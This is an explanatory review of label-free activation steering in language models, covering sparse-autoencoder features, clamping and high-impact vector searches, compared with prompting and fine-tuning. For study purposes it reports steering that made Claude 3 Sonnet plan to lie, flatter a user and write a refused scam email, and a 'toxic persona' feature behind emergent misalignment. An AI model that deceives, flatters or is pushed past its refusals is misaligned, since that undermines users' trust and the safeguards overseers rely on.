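# Steering a language model's internal units without labels, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

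## What internal units are and what it means to steer them without labels

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. To make a model flatter less or write more cheerfully, people normally either change its input text (prompting) or train it further, which changes its weights (fine-tuning). The weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one input to the next. Activation steering, a third method, leaves the prompt and the weights alone and changes the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs.

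Steering a model requires knowing which of its internal numbers to change and by how much. Most methods determine this from example texts that people have labeled as showing a trait or not. Other methods are meant to work without labels, but researchers disagree about whether they do, and about whether they control the model as well as prompting or fine-tuning.

### From text to activations

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (often "MLP"), which works on each token's numbers separately. Neither part replaces the list. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, an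 idea they usually trace to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Following *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), with *h* for one token's list and *ℓ* for the layer, the update is

*h*(*ℓ*) = *h*(*ℓ*−1) + attention + MLP

where attention works from *h*(*ℓ*−1) and the MLP from *h*(*ℓ*−1) plus whatever attention has just added. After the last layer the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

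These lists are long. GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, keeps 1,600 numbers per token. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. Any such number, or list of numbers, is called an activation. A change to one activation spreads, because every later layer reads the altered stream and later tokens attend to earlier ones. Steering depends on this spread, since it means one small edit in the middle of the network can affect a whole reply.

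The simplest unit to edit is a neuron. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) defines a neuron as a single dimension of any activation, though in practice researchers mostly mean the numbers in the middle of an MLP. Each of those numbers goes through its own nonlinear function, which gives some reason to treat it as a separate unit. By contrast, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that nothing in the construction of the residual stream favours one set of axes over another, so there is no reason to expect a concept to correspond to a single coordinate there.

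Researchers therefore study directions. A direction is a fixed mixture of coordinates, such as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Multiplying an activation's coordinates by these weights and summing the results gives the projection, which measures how much of the direction the activation contains. Much of the field works from the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that concepts such as honesty or cheerfulness correspond roughly to directions and that the projection gives their intensity. Sparse features, which a small network called a sparse autoencoder learns from large numbers of activations, are also directions.

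### Adding, fixing and removing

The basic operation is an addition:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is the steering vector, a list of numbers as long as *h*, and *α* is the steering strength. A negative *α* steers in the opposite direction.

A value of *α* alone doesn't show how strong a push is, because some researchers first scale *v* to length one and others keep its original length. The stream also gets longer with depth, exponentially in several models, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), so a push that overwhelms an early layer may have little effect on a late one. Some papers therefore state strength as a share of the activation's own length. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used 1%, 2.5% and 5%. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function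 in a Large Language Model*, used 50% of the average length, over several middle layers, in one experiment on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is ten times the largest share used in the other study.

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever was there before. Two other operations look first. Let *u* be *v* scaled to length one, and let *p* be the projection of *h* on *u*. To fix the unit at a chosen value *c*, one computes

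*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *p*)*u*

and to remove the direction altogether,

*h*′ = *h* − *pu*

which is the same thing with *c* = 0. Fixing a single neuron is the special case in which *u* has a one in a single place and zeros elsewhere. There are one-sided versions as well: *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a cap, which pulls the projection down to a threshold only when it is above it, and a floor, which does the reverse. Khan and colleagues also allow removal by degrees, subtracting only a fraction of *pu*.

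### Where the vector comes from

The simplest method is activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. It needs no training and only a pair of prompts. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer for each, and subtracted the "Hate" recording from the "Love" one. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream while the model processed another prompt. With this addition, the model continued a prompt that began with hatred as a declaration of love.

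A single pair is noisy, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper that later work usually cites under the name Rimsky, used hundreds of contrast pairs instead. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question, once with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and once with the other letter. Only the letter differs within a pair, so most of what belongs to the question cancels in the subtraction. With *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ for the activations at the two letters, the vector is

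*v* = average of (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻) = average of *a*⁺ − average of *a*⁻

and the usual name for it is the difference-in-means vector. They added it at every token after the user's prompt.

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one in which the model accepts being changed) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a multiplier of +1 and 0.45 with −1. Steering towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not raise the average probability of the sycophantic answer on this test, which was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with +1 and 0.56 with −1.

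As a toy example with two coordinates, suppose two texts with the trait have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and their partners without it have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so *v* = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so *u* = (0.6, 0.8). Two new texts with activations (2, 1) and (7, 6) have projections 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 9, so the second text already has plenty of the trait.

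| Operation | Starting from (2, 1), projection 2 | Starting from (7, 6), projection 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add *v* with *α* = 1 | (5, 5), projection 7 | (10, 10), projection 14 |
| Fix the projection at 5 | (3.8, 3.4), projection 5 | (4.6, 2.8), projection 5 |
| Remove the direction | (0.8, −0.6), projection 0 | (1.6, −1.2), projection 0 |

Addition keeps the two texts seven apart and moves one of them to 14, well past the 9.2 of the most extreme training example. Fixing sets both to the same value. Removal leaves only the component perpendicular to *u*, so it gives the same result if the sign of *u* is wrong, whereas addition with the wrong sign has the opposite of the intended effect. The strength in the example is also crude, since the added vector is more than twice as long as (2, 1), which has a length of about 2.2.

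### What "label-free" can mean

A method can work without labels while finding units, choosing among them, or applying the chosen unit to a new input. Papers tend to use one word for all three, even though a method that uses no labels at one of these stages often relies heavily on them at another.

Contrast pairs are labels. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) makes this explicit by splitting the pairs into single examples marked +1 and −1. Having a model write the examples only moves the labelling to another step. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), each text inherits its label from the prompt that produced it, and a second model then removes texts that don't fit. Even "Love" and "Hate" are two labelled examples, though they take very little effort to write. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) defends contrast pairs as normal practice,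 easy to construct and common to all the main methods it compares, but concedes in the same passage that depending on them is an inherent limitation.

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) contrasts this with steering vectors, which usually start from a behaviour that somebody picked in advance. A difference-in-means vector can also be computed without labels. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions doing this by sorting the activations into two groups with a clustering algorithm and subtracting one group's average from the other's. The "unsupervised" method in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) is harder to classify. It weights each input by how far the model's own output probabilities favour one of two concepts, such as femaleness over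 maleness. These probabilities replace an annotator's labels, but somebody still has to name the two concepts.

Unsupervised learning produces many unnamed units, so choosing a "cheerfulness feature" to steer with means first identifying one. A person or a language model can read the texts on which a feature is most active, or a labelled dataset can be used to find the feature that best separates cheerful texts from others. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges* warns that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict what it does when someone turns it up, and that the desired concept may not be among the learned features. Choosing a feature therefore requires some of the supervision that was avoided in finding the features. The approach can still be worthwhile, because one sparse autoencoder can be used for many concepts and each may need little labelling.

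Steering is easy to apply without labels because most methods add the same vector to every input. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a more selective method, which keeps several directions for one concept and picks the one that best matches the current activation. This method also needs no label for the input, although its directions come from contrastive data. Contrastive activation addition is label-free only when it is applied, so needing no labels at this stage is a weak basis for calling a method label-free.

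In all three cases, someone also has to choose a layer and a strength, and choosing well requires knowing which outputs are better. Turner and colleagues searched a grid of layers and strengths and tried different prompt pairs until their demonstrations worked. Panickssery and colleagues compared all layers on test questions, and limited the strength after both human readers and GPT-4 found that larger multipliers spoiled the text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) counts 110 steered runs for each behaviour, from 22 layers at 5 strengths, with labelled validation questions used to pick the best setting. The paper proposes ranking layers by how well the training activations separate along the steering direction. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the top three layers took 15 runs and recovered a median of 97% of the best achievable gain. However, the ranking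 comes from contrast pairs, and the final choice still uses validation answers. A sparse feature found without any labels also needs a strength, and someone or something to judge the result.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) describes a label-free way to find the direction for valence, or how positive or negative a text feels. The method uses about fifty short paragraphs for each of nine categories: eight emotions and neutral. It averages the model's activations within each category and takes the direction along which the nine averages vary most. No paragraph is labelled positive or negative, and Radwan counts only 18 "supervision events" (nine category names and nine writing prompts), far fewer than the 6,920 labelled sentences behind the competing supervised classifier. But the paragraphs are still grouped by emotion, because each was written from a prompt that specified its category.

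The method uses further supervision after the axis is calculated, in the form of a few labels. The calculation doesn't determine which end of the axis is positive, so Radwan used labelled positive examples to orient it for classification. Labels were also used to choose the layer. In Qwen3-8B, the axis performed at chance halfway up the network and worked only after a search over five layers, which were scored on labelled film-review sentences.

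### Expressing, recognising and having an emotion

Valence also raises the question of whether an "emotion direction" corresponds to expressing an emotion, recognising it or having it. A model expresses an emotion when its output reads as cheerful or angry. It recognises one when it registers the emotion in its input, as when it classifies a review as negative. Having an emotion means feeling it, which is different from both. Affective control means controlling the mood that a model's output expresses, but much of the evidence for emotion directions comes from recognition.

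A direction that a model relies on to classify sentiment may have little effect on the sentiment of the text it generates. When Radwan removed the valence axis from three models, sentiment classification accuracy fell by 5.5, 15.8 and 37.2 percentage points. The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B and left its accuracy at chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point. Adding the axis during generation tests whether it also affects expression, and the results differed by model family. In Llama and Mistral models, the strength of the addition correlated with the sentiment of the text at up to 0.45, while in Qwen and Gemma models the correlation stayed below 0.05.

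Those large drops also need careful interpretation, because Radwan measured them with a separate classifier trained on the unaltered activations. Removing a direction that the classifier relied on was bound to make it less accurate. Khan and colleagues instead used the model's own answer, comparing the probabilities it gave to "positive" and "negative". In two smaller Qwen models, they removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions. On tweets, this lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random directions matched for size of change. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points and were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models and directions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the evidence that models use such directions in their own judgements of sentiment looks much weaker than it did from the 37-point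 drop alone.

Sofroniew and colleagues tried to separate the user's emotion from that of the reply inside one model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, and averaged the activations to get a vector for each emotion. This method uses labels, since each story comes with its emotion word. They then wrote eight prompts in which the fitting reply has a different tone from the user's message. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with their activity just before the reply. Activity just before the reply better predicted the emotion in the reply, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. However, they tested only eight prompts and measured the emotion in the replies with the vectors themselves, not with human readers.

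Recognition can also depend on something other than the speaker's feelings. In another of their tests, a user reports feeling great after taking a painkiller. When the dose in the message rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user sounded just as happy.

Neither group treats its findings as evidence that a model feels anything. Khan and colleagues define their vectors as directions associated with labelled emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour, which they say do not imply subjective experience. They measure classification accuracy, activity along a vector, and changes in what the model writes or prefers. A model could score the same on all of these measures whether or not it has feelings.

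## The case for steering single neurons and sparse features

The case for steering single neurons and sparse features rests on results in which training without labels produces a unit that people can find, name and use to control the model's output. In 2017, for example, three researchers at OpenAI found a single number inside a language model that tracked whether a review was favourable. The model had learned only to predict the next character, without sentiment labels. When the researchers overwrote the number, the tone of the model's reviews changed to match.

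### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a multiplicative LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took a month on four graphics processors, according to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). The model read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and carried information forward in 4,096 numbers, called units.

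To see how much the units had captured about sentiment, the researchers ran labelled sentences through the finished network, kept the 4,096 values at the end of each sentence, and trained a simple linear classifier on them. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. With only 11 labelled sentences, it matched an earlier neural network that had used all 6,920.

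The classifier's training included an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and so pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. The researchers noticed that surprisingly few units kept nonzero weights, and that one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB film reviews, its values fell into two well-separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88%.

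Radford and colleagues then let the model generate text while holding the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. With +1 it generated praise for a hammock and a pair of trousers, and with −1 it generated complaints about a blank package and wasted money. All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some contained positive ones too, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed random samples and did not count how often the tone came out right, so their evidence that the unit controls the sentiment of generated text is much less precise than their evidence that it detects sentiment.

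The researchers used labelled reviews to choose which of the 4,096 units to look at and to set the cut-off. But the unit already existed, and the labels did not change the network.

### Why a neuron often has several meanings

Radford and colleagues could not explain why a single unit represented sentiment. They suggested that the network stores a reviewer's attitude because it helps predict much of the review. They also suggested that the LSTM's gates, which scale each unit separately, may favor representing a concept in one unit. OpenAI expected the phenomenon to be a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step in their input.

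The expectation has held up better for concepts than for single neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., Anthropic, May 2024) examined a random sample of 50 neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Increasing such a neuron's activation would affect all of those meanings at once.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks represent more concepts than they have coordinates by using nearly perpendicular directions. A space with 1,000 coordinates has room for only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more nearly perpendicular ones. These directions overlap, but they seldom interfere with each other because most concepts are absent from most texts. As a result, each concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

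Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent cheerfulness, arithmetic and French. It can give them evenly spaced directions, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Raising the second neuron by 1 then moves the activation 0.87 towards arithmetic and 0.87 away from French. Raising the first by 1 adds 1 to cheerfulness and subtracts 0.5 from each of the others. This second change has side effects even though it follows cheerfulness's own direction, because the three directions are far from perpendicular. With thousands of neurons the directions can overlap much less, so steering along them can have smaller side effects, but only if someone knows which directions to use.

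### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a way to estimate those directions. Researchers run the language model on ordinary text, record the activations at one layer, and train a second, much simpler network on the recordings. Papers on the method usually write the activation as *x* instead of *h*. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature *i*:

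*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The product *w*ᵢ · *x* measures how well the activation matches the feature's detector weights, *b*ᵢ shifts the result, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A feature is therefore either off, at exactly zero, or on to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the feature directions *d*ᵢ and a constant list of numbers *b*₀:

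*x̂* = *b*₀ + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, shifts and directions to lower a loss with two parts:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every feature that is on, with *λ* setting the penalty's weight. Each feature's strength is multiplied by ‖*d*ᵢ‖, the length of its direction, because otherwise the network could nearly eliminate the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. Neither part uses labels or concept names.

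The penalty matters because many sets of directions could rebuild the same activations. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7*λ*. The single direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5*λ*. If activations often lie along this line, using this direction reduces the penalty, so training tends to learn it. Researchers hope that patterns which recur in this way correspond to concepts that people recognise.

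The penalty has a drawback called shrinkage, which means it pushes strengths below their true values. In the example, with *λ* = 1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.5, below the true 5. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two newer versions that enforce sparsity differently. Top-K keeps the *K* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

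Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger autoencoders were useless. In the largest, about 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

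Most of the features that activated were not copies of neurons. In a random subset from the smallest autoencoder, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, also wrote explanations that predicted activity better for 100 random features than for 100 random neurons.

The features do not cover everything the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it occurred in text. The researchers estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with around a billion working features. By this reasoning, features for common moods should be fairly easy to find, and those for rare or subtle moods harder. Larger autoencoders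 can also split a concept into narrower features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to eleven in the largest, so someone looking for one feature to steer with may find several candidates.

### Steering by clamping

To steer with a feature, researchers clamp it, which means replacing its strength *f* with a chosen value *c*. The unexplained part of the activation could cause trouble here, since a model that received only the rebuilt version *x̂* would lose information. Templeton and colleagues therefore split the activation into *x̂* and an error, changed the feature inside *x̂*, and added the error back:

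*x*′ = *x̂* + (*c* − *f*)*d* + error = *x* + (*c* − *f*)*d*

Clamping changes only the chosen feature's contribution to the activation. If the feature's strength *f* is 2 and the clamp value *c* is 10, clamping adds 8*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction. With *d* = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2, 1) becomes (6.8, 7.4). The same setting adds 10*d* at a token where the feature is off, and nothing at a token where its strength is already 10.

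This resembles fixing a projection, but *f* comes from the encoder, which has a threshold. The difference is clearest in suppression. Clamping a feature to zero changes activations only at tokens where the encoder has detected it, whereas removing a direction changes every activation with any component along it, including components that come from other, overlapping concepts.

The researchers expressed *c* as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 and applied them at every token. Interesting effects usually required values the model would not produce by itself, while values around 100 times the maximum tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that large values are necessary because a feature normally activates alongside related features, while clamping changes only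 one.

### What clamping did in Claude 3 Sonnet

One feature activated on a misspelled variable name in Python. It also activated on the same mistake in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, but not on the same spelling mistake in an English sentence. The researchers concluded that it represented errors in code. When they clamped it to three times its maximum activation, Claude predicted an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to minus five times the maximum, Claude ignored a real bug and predicted the output the code would have produced without it. With a slightly different prompt, Claude rewrote the code without the bug, although this result depended on the details of the prompt.

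Other features changed the model's tone, its honesty or its description of itself.

| Feature | Value, as a multiple of its maximum | What Claude 3 Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Addition in code | 5 | Gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" |
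| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its written-out reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Admitted that it could not really forget a word it had been told to forget |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write |
| AI assistant | −2 | Described itself as a person |

These demonstrations are good evidence because the researchers named each feature from texts in which it was on, then often steered with it in prompts where it was off. A name that captured only an accidental pattern in the texts would be unlikely to predict the effect of steering in those prompts.

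In a related experiment on emotion, the researchers gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much this reduced the probability of "sad" relative to "happy" as the next word. The two features with the largest effects represented wanting to be alone and sadness. The model had formed both features without labels and used them as recognisable intermediate steps in predicting the emotion.

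The results do not show how reliably clamping controlled the model's output. The researchers chose features for their clear effects and showed sample outputs instead of success rates over many prompts. They aimed to establish that the features had the expected effects, and they did not rigorously compare clamping with other methods.

Templeton and colleagues made one small comparison between clamping features and using ordinary steering vectors. For seven concepts on which clamping had worked, they built vectors from the one or two positive and negative examples that had been enough to find the feature. The vectors worked about as well as clamping for two concepts and failed to steer usefully for the other five, which included sycophancy and secrecy. The comparison favours features because it includes only concepts on which clamping had succeeded, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge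 that vectors made from more examples might do as well or better. The results therefore support only a narrower advantage for features. When somebody has only a couple of examples, it may be better to use them to look up a ready-made direction than to compute a new one.

### What laboratories reported in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed later example is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, leads it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to know what this fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, one of the company's main models at the time.

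They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer. They compared the features' activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They steered with each of these and selected the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. To interpret the ten features, they read the texts that activated each one most and used OpenAI's o3 model to describe the features. The strongest feature was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

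The features also allowed some finer control. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Several other features in the top ten also concerned sarcasm. Someone writing contrast pairs for "malicious" behaviour would probably not have thought to separate sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues report that the autoencoder let them make progress faster than simpler methods of finding directions.

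They acknowledge that their case was favourable, since the bad behaviour was already known and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning was brief. They also relied on test prompts and a grading model for supervision. When they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they still needed graded answers to establish which features caused the behaviour.

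Outside researchers can now run such experiments. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two-way test, steering features up in normal models and down in misaligned ones, to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It uses autoencoders that other groups had made public.

The supply of public autoencoders has grown quickly, so people using the models they cover can skip training their own, the step that takes the most compute. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides them for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and presents the features as tools for developing models as well as interpreting them. Alibaba Cloud lists 14 sets of autoencoders for seven models, trained on half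 a billion tokens from the models' own pretraining data.

Anthropic has used features mainly to investigate its models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's capabilities and safety, was the company's first system card to draw on tools of this general kind. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools tried in its alignment assessment. Der, Kamath and Thompson describe the usual procedure in a June 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Researchers start from a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the important features that were active. These often reflect more general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested. Such work is more direct evidence that people can find and name useful features than that features make good controls.

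Google DeepMind, however, says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, even as it releases a larger set of them.

### Is naming a feature labelling after the fact?

A critic can argue that steering with features only moves the labelling from before training to after it, since somebody has to identify a feature before steering with it.

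Labelling is increasingly automatic. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for every neuron in GPT-2, though OpenAI called the explanations imperfect. For sparse features, Templeton and colleagues had a model write an explanation from a feature's activity, then scored the explanation by how well the model could use it to predict the feature's activity on new text. This saves people work, but it doesn't answer the critic, because the model's knowledge of concepts replaces the annotator's.

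When a steering vector is built from contrast pairs, the labels determine its direction, so different pairs give a different vector and mistakes in the pairs become part of it. A feature's direction is fixed before anyone names it, so a wrong name doesn't change the direction and somebody else can correct it. The name is a hypothesis that new texts or a steering experiment can contradict.

Finding features also takes little labelling. Checking which features were most active on the word "Bridge" in the Golden Gate Bridge's name was enough to find the feature for the bridge. More abstract concepts usually required a handful of prompts, including some without the concept to exclude features for punctuation or sentence form. Finding a feature for unsafe code required a small labelled dataset and a classifier. *LangFIR* uses text in a single language to find features that steer a model into that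 language, so the only label is the language of the text.

Most importantly, features can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. For example, researchers came across the internal-conflict feature while looking at what was active just before Claude claimed to have forgotten a word. Templeton and colleagues also cite research on a small model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had first looked for a representation of the color of the piece on each square, but the model represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. Labels for black and white would have reflected the researchers' assumption. But sparse autoencoders have not done well on this game either. Robert Aizi reported in 2024 that they found only 9 of 180 features for the state of the board.

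The critic is right about the labels, but people need a name for almost any control before they can use it. The more serious problem is that the names can be wrong in ways that matter for steering.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested this on small open models in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature was most active on text in which an AI explains that it is only an AI, so its natural name was "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave this disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When the researchers added the feature's direction at about a third of the typical length of an activation, the model began to replace the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although the feature's name would predict more disclaimers. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared completely. In Gemma-2-2B,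 steering a similar feature in the negative direction replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

On this account, the name described what the feature did within its usual range, and steering pushed the feature outside that range. The evidence for Qwen is weaker than for Gemma, since only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch of this kind, because steering strong enough to change the text's style had already degraded the text. The result shows that a sensible name can fail to predict what steering a feature will do, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

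Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that naming features one at a time can miss what they do together. Three Qwen features had names connected with philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder, none of which suggests a role in cooking instructions. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three replaced the recipe's content with placeholder words.

Steering at several strengths, as they recommend, would catch some of these mistakes. But someone has to judge the outputs, so getting better names this way takes more supervision than naming a feature from the texts that activate it most. This is one reason some researchers choose features by their effect on the output.

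*Steering LLMs?* (2026) replaces feature names written by a language model with names derived from labelled datasets, and finds that sparse features then steer much better than earlier tests had suggested, though still not quite as well as prompting. This strengthens the case for sparse features, because part of their poor record came from choosing the wrong ones. It also shows that good labels are still valuable even though the autoencoder learns its features without them.

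## The case for searching for directions that change behaviour most

A sparse autoencoder learns directions that recur in ordinary text, and someone then has to find out what turning each one up does. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, instead search for a vector that changes a later layer's activations as much as possible when added at an early layer. They look at what the steered model writes only afterwards. The search needs no examples of the desired behaviour, and a single prompt can be enough.

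In Mack's experiments, random vectors usually left the model's reply unchanged or slightly reworded. The suggested explanation is that later layers damp most changes. If so, a vector of the same length that has a large effect probably lies along directions that the later layers use. This should hold even for directions that ordinary text rarely activates, which a sparse autoencoder is unlikely to learn. Searching for vectors with large effects might therefore find behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances.

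### How the search works

Call the added vector *θ*, the early layer the source and the later layer the target. Let *D* be the distance between the target layer's activations with and without steering, measured at one token of one prompt. The search maximises

sum over prompts of (sum over tokens of *D*ᵖ)^(1/*q*), with ‖*θ*‖ = *R*

The search fixes the length of *θ* at *R* because it could otherwise increase the objective just by making *θ* longer. Small values of *R* barely change the reply, and large values turn the text to gibberish. For most of the examples Mack tried, some value in between gave fluent but different replies. The recommended range is 0.1 to 10.

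By default, the source is layer 8 and the target is eight layers from the end. This choice is based on a hypothesis that early layers process the text's meaning, middle layers form something like a plan for the reply, and the last layers turn the plan into tokens. If so, steering at an early layer could change the plan, and the change would appear at the target layer before it becomes particular words.

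The exponent *p*, usually 2 or 4, controls how strongly the search favours large changes at a few tokens. Suppose one vector changes two tokens by 3 each, and another changes only one token, by 4. With *p* = 2 the first vector scores 18 and the second 16, but with *p* = 4 they score 162 and 256. The other exponent, *q*, is normally 1 or *p*. Setting it to *p* helps the search get started when *p* is large, because tiny changes raised to the fourth power leave the objective almost flat. The user can also restrict the sum to certain tokens, such as the last few in the prompt.

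The search starts with a random *θ* and repeatedly makes the small adjustment that would increase the objective fastest, while keeping the length of *θ* at *R*. Different starting points can lead to different vectors. To get more variety, Mack learned the vectors one at a time and required each to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

As a linear example, suppose the layers between source and target triple the first coordinate of *θ* and leave the second unchanged, and suppose *R* = 2. The vector (2, 0) becomes (6, 0), an effect of 6, while (0, 2) stays the same, an effect of 2. A vector halfway between them, (1.41, 1.41), becomes (4.24, 1.41), an effect of about 4.5. The search therefore returns (2, 0) or its opposite (−2, 0), which scores the same. The next search, restricted to perpendicular vectors, returns (0, 2) or (0, −2). The calculation doesn't take into account what the coordinates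 represent, so the first might be politeness, the language of the reply, or something that ruins the text.

### What the search found

Mack learned 32 perpendicular vectors for Qwen-14B-Chat from one question. Most only reworded the model's unsteered reply, but Mack discusses four that did more. One made the model answer ambiguous questions as if they were about Minecraft, so it recommended raw fish when asked how to tame a cat. Another made it answer as if the user were playing Dungeons & Dragons, so it listed spells and potions when asked about becoming invisible.

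Both vectors worked on questions unlike the one used to find them, which is better evidence of a general effect than a single odd reply. However, the Minecraft vector also caused the model to wrongly recommend fish for taming a wolf in the game, although the unsteered model could give the right answer.

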